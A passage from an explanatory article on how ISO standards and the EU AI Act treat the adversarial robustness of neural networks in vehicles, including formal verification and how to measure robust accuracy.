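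The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026. In June 2026, ISO began work on a technical report about applying it to specific automotive uses. Carmakers that base their safety arguments on the 2024 text can expect the guidance to change.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to try to prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a defined range. Such a proof complements a test like AutoAttack. If attacks break a classifier on 40 of 100 images and a proof covers 50 others, its robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%. The proof requires a mathematical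 description of the permitted inputs, which is easy to write for small pixel changes but much harder for all the stickers someone might put on a sign.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring a common measure. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks providers must address where appropriate. It also directs the European Commission to work with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it gives no figure for robustness.

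Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them mostly to the EU's existing vehicle legislation. When the Commission adopts new rules under that legislation for AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. EU Regulation 2022/1426, one of the texts that Gao found lacking, is part of that legislation, so a robustness test would fit well in a future revision of it. The Commission would still be free to choose between a single score, a set of minimum results and a driving test.
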